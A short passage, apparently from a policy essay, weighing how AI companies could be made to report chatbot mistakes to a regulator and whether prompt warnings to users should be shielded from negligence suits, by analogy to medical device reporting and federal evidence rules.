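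Companies could also have to report such mistakes to a regulator, as medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries. New York's amended bill would only have the attorney general run a complaints website, which would miss harm that users don't notice. But companies might avoid looking for mistakes if every report could help someone sue them. Federal evidence rules address a similar problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence. Lawmakers could protect prompt warnings to users in the same way, while still letting a harmed user use the original conversation as evidence.
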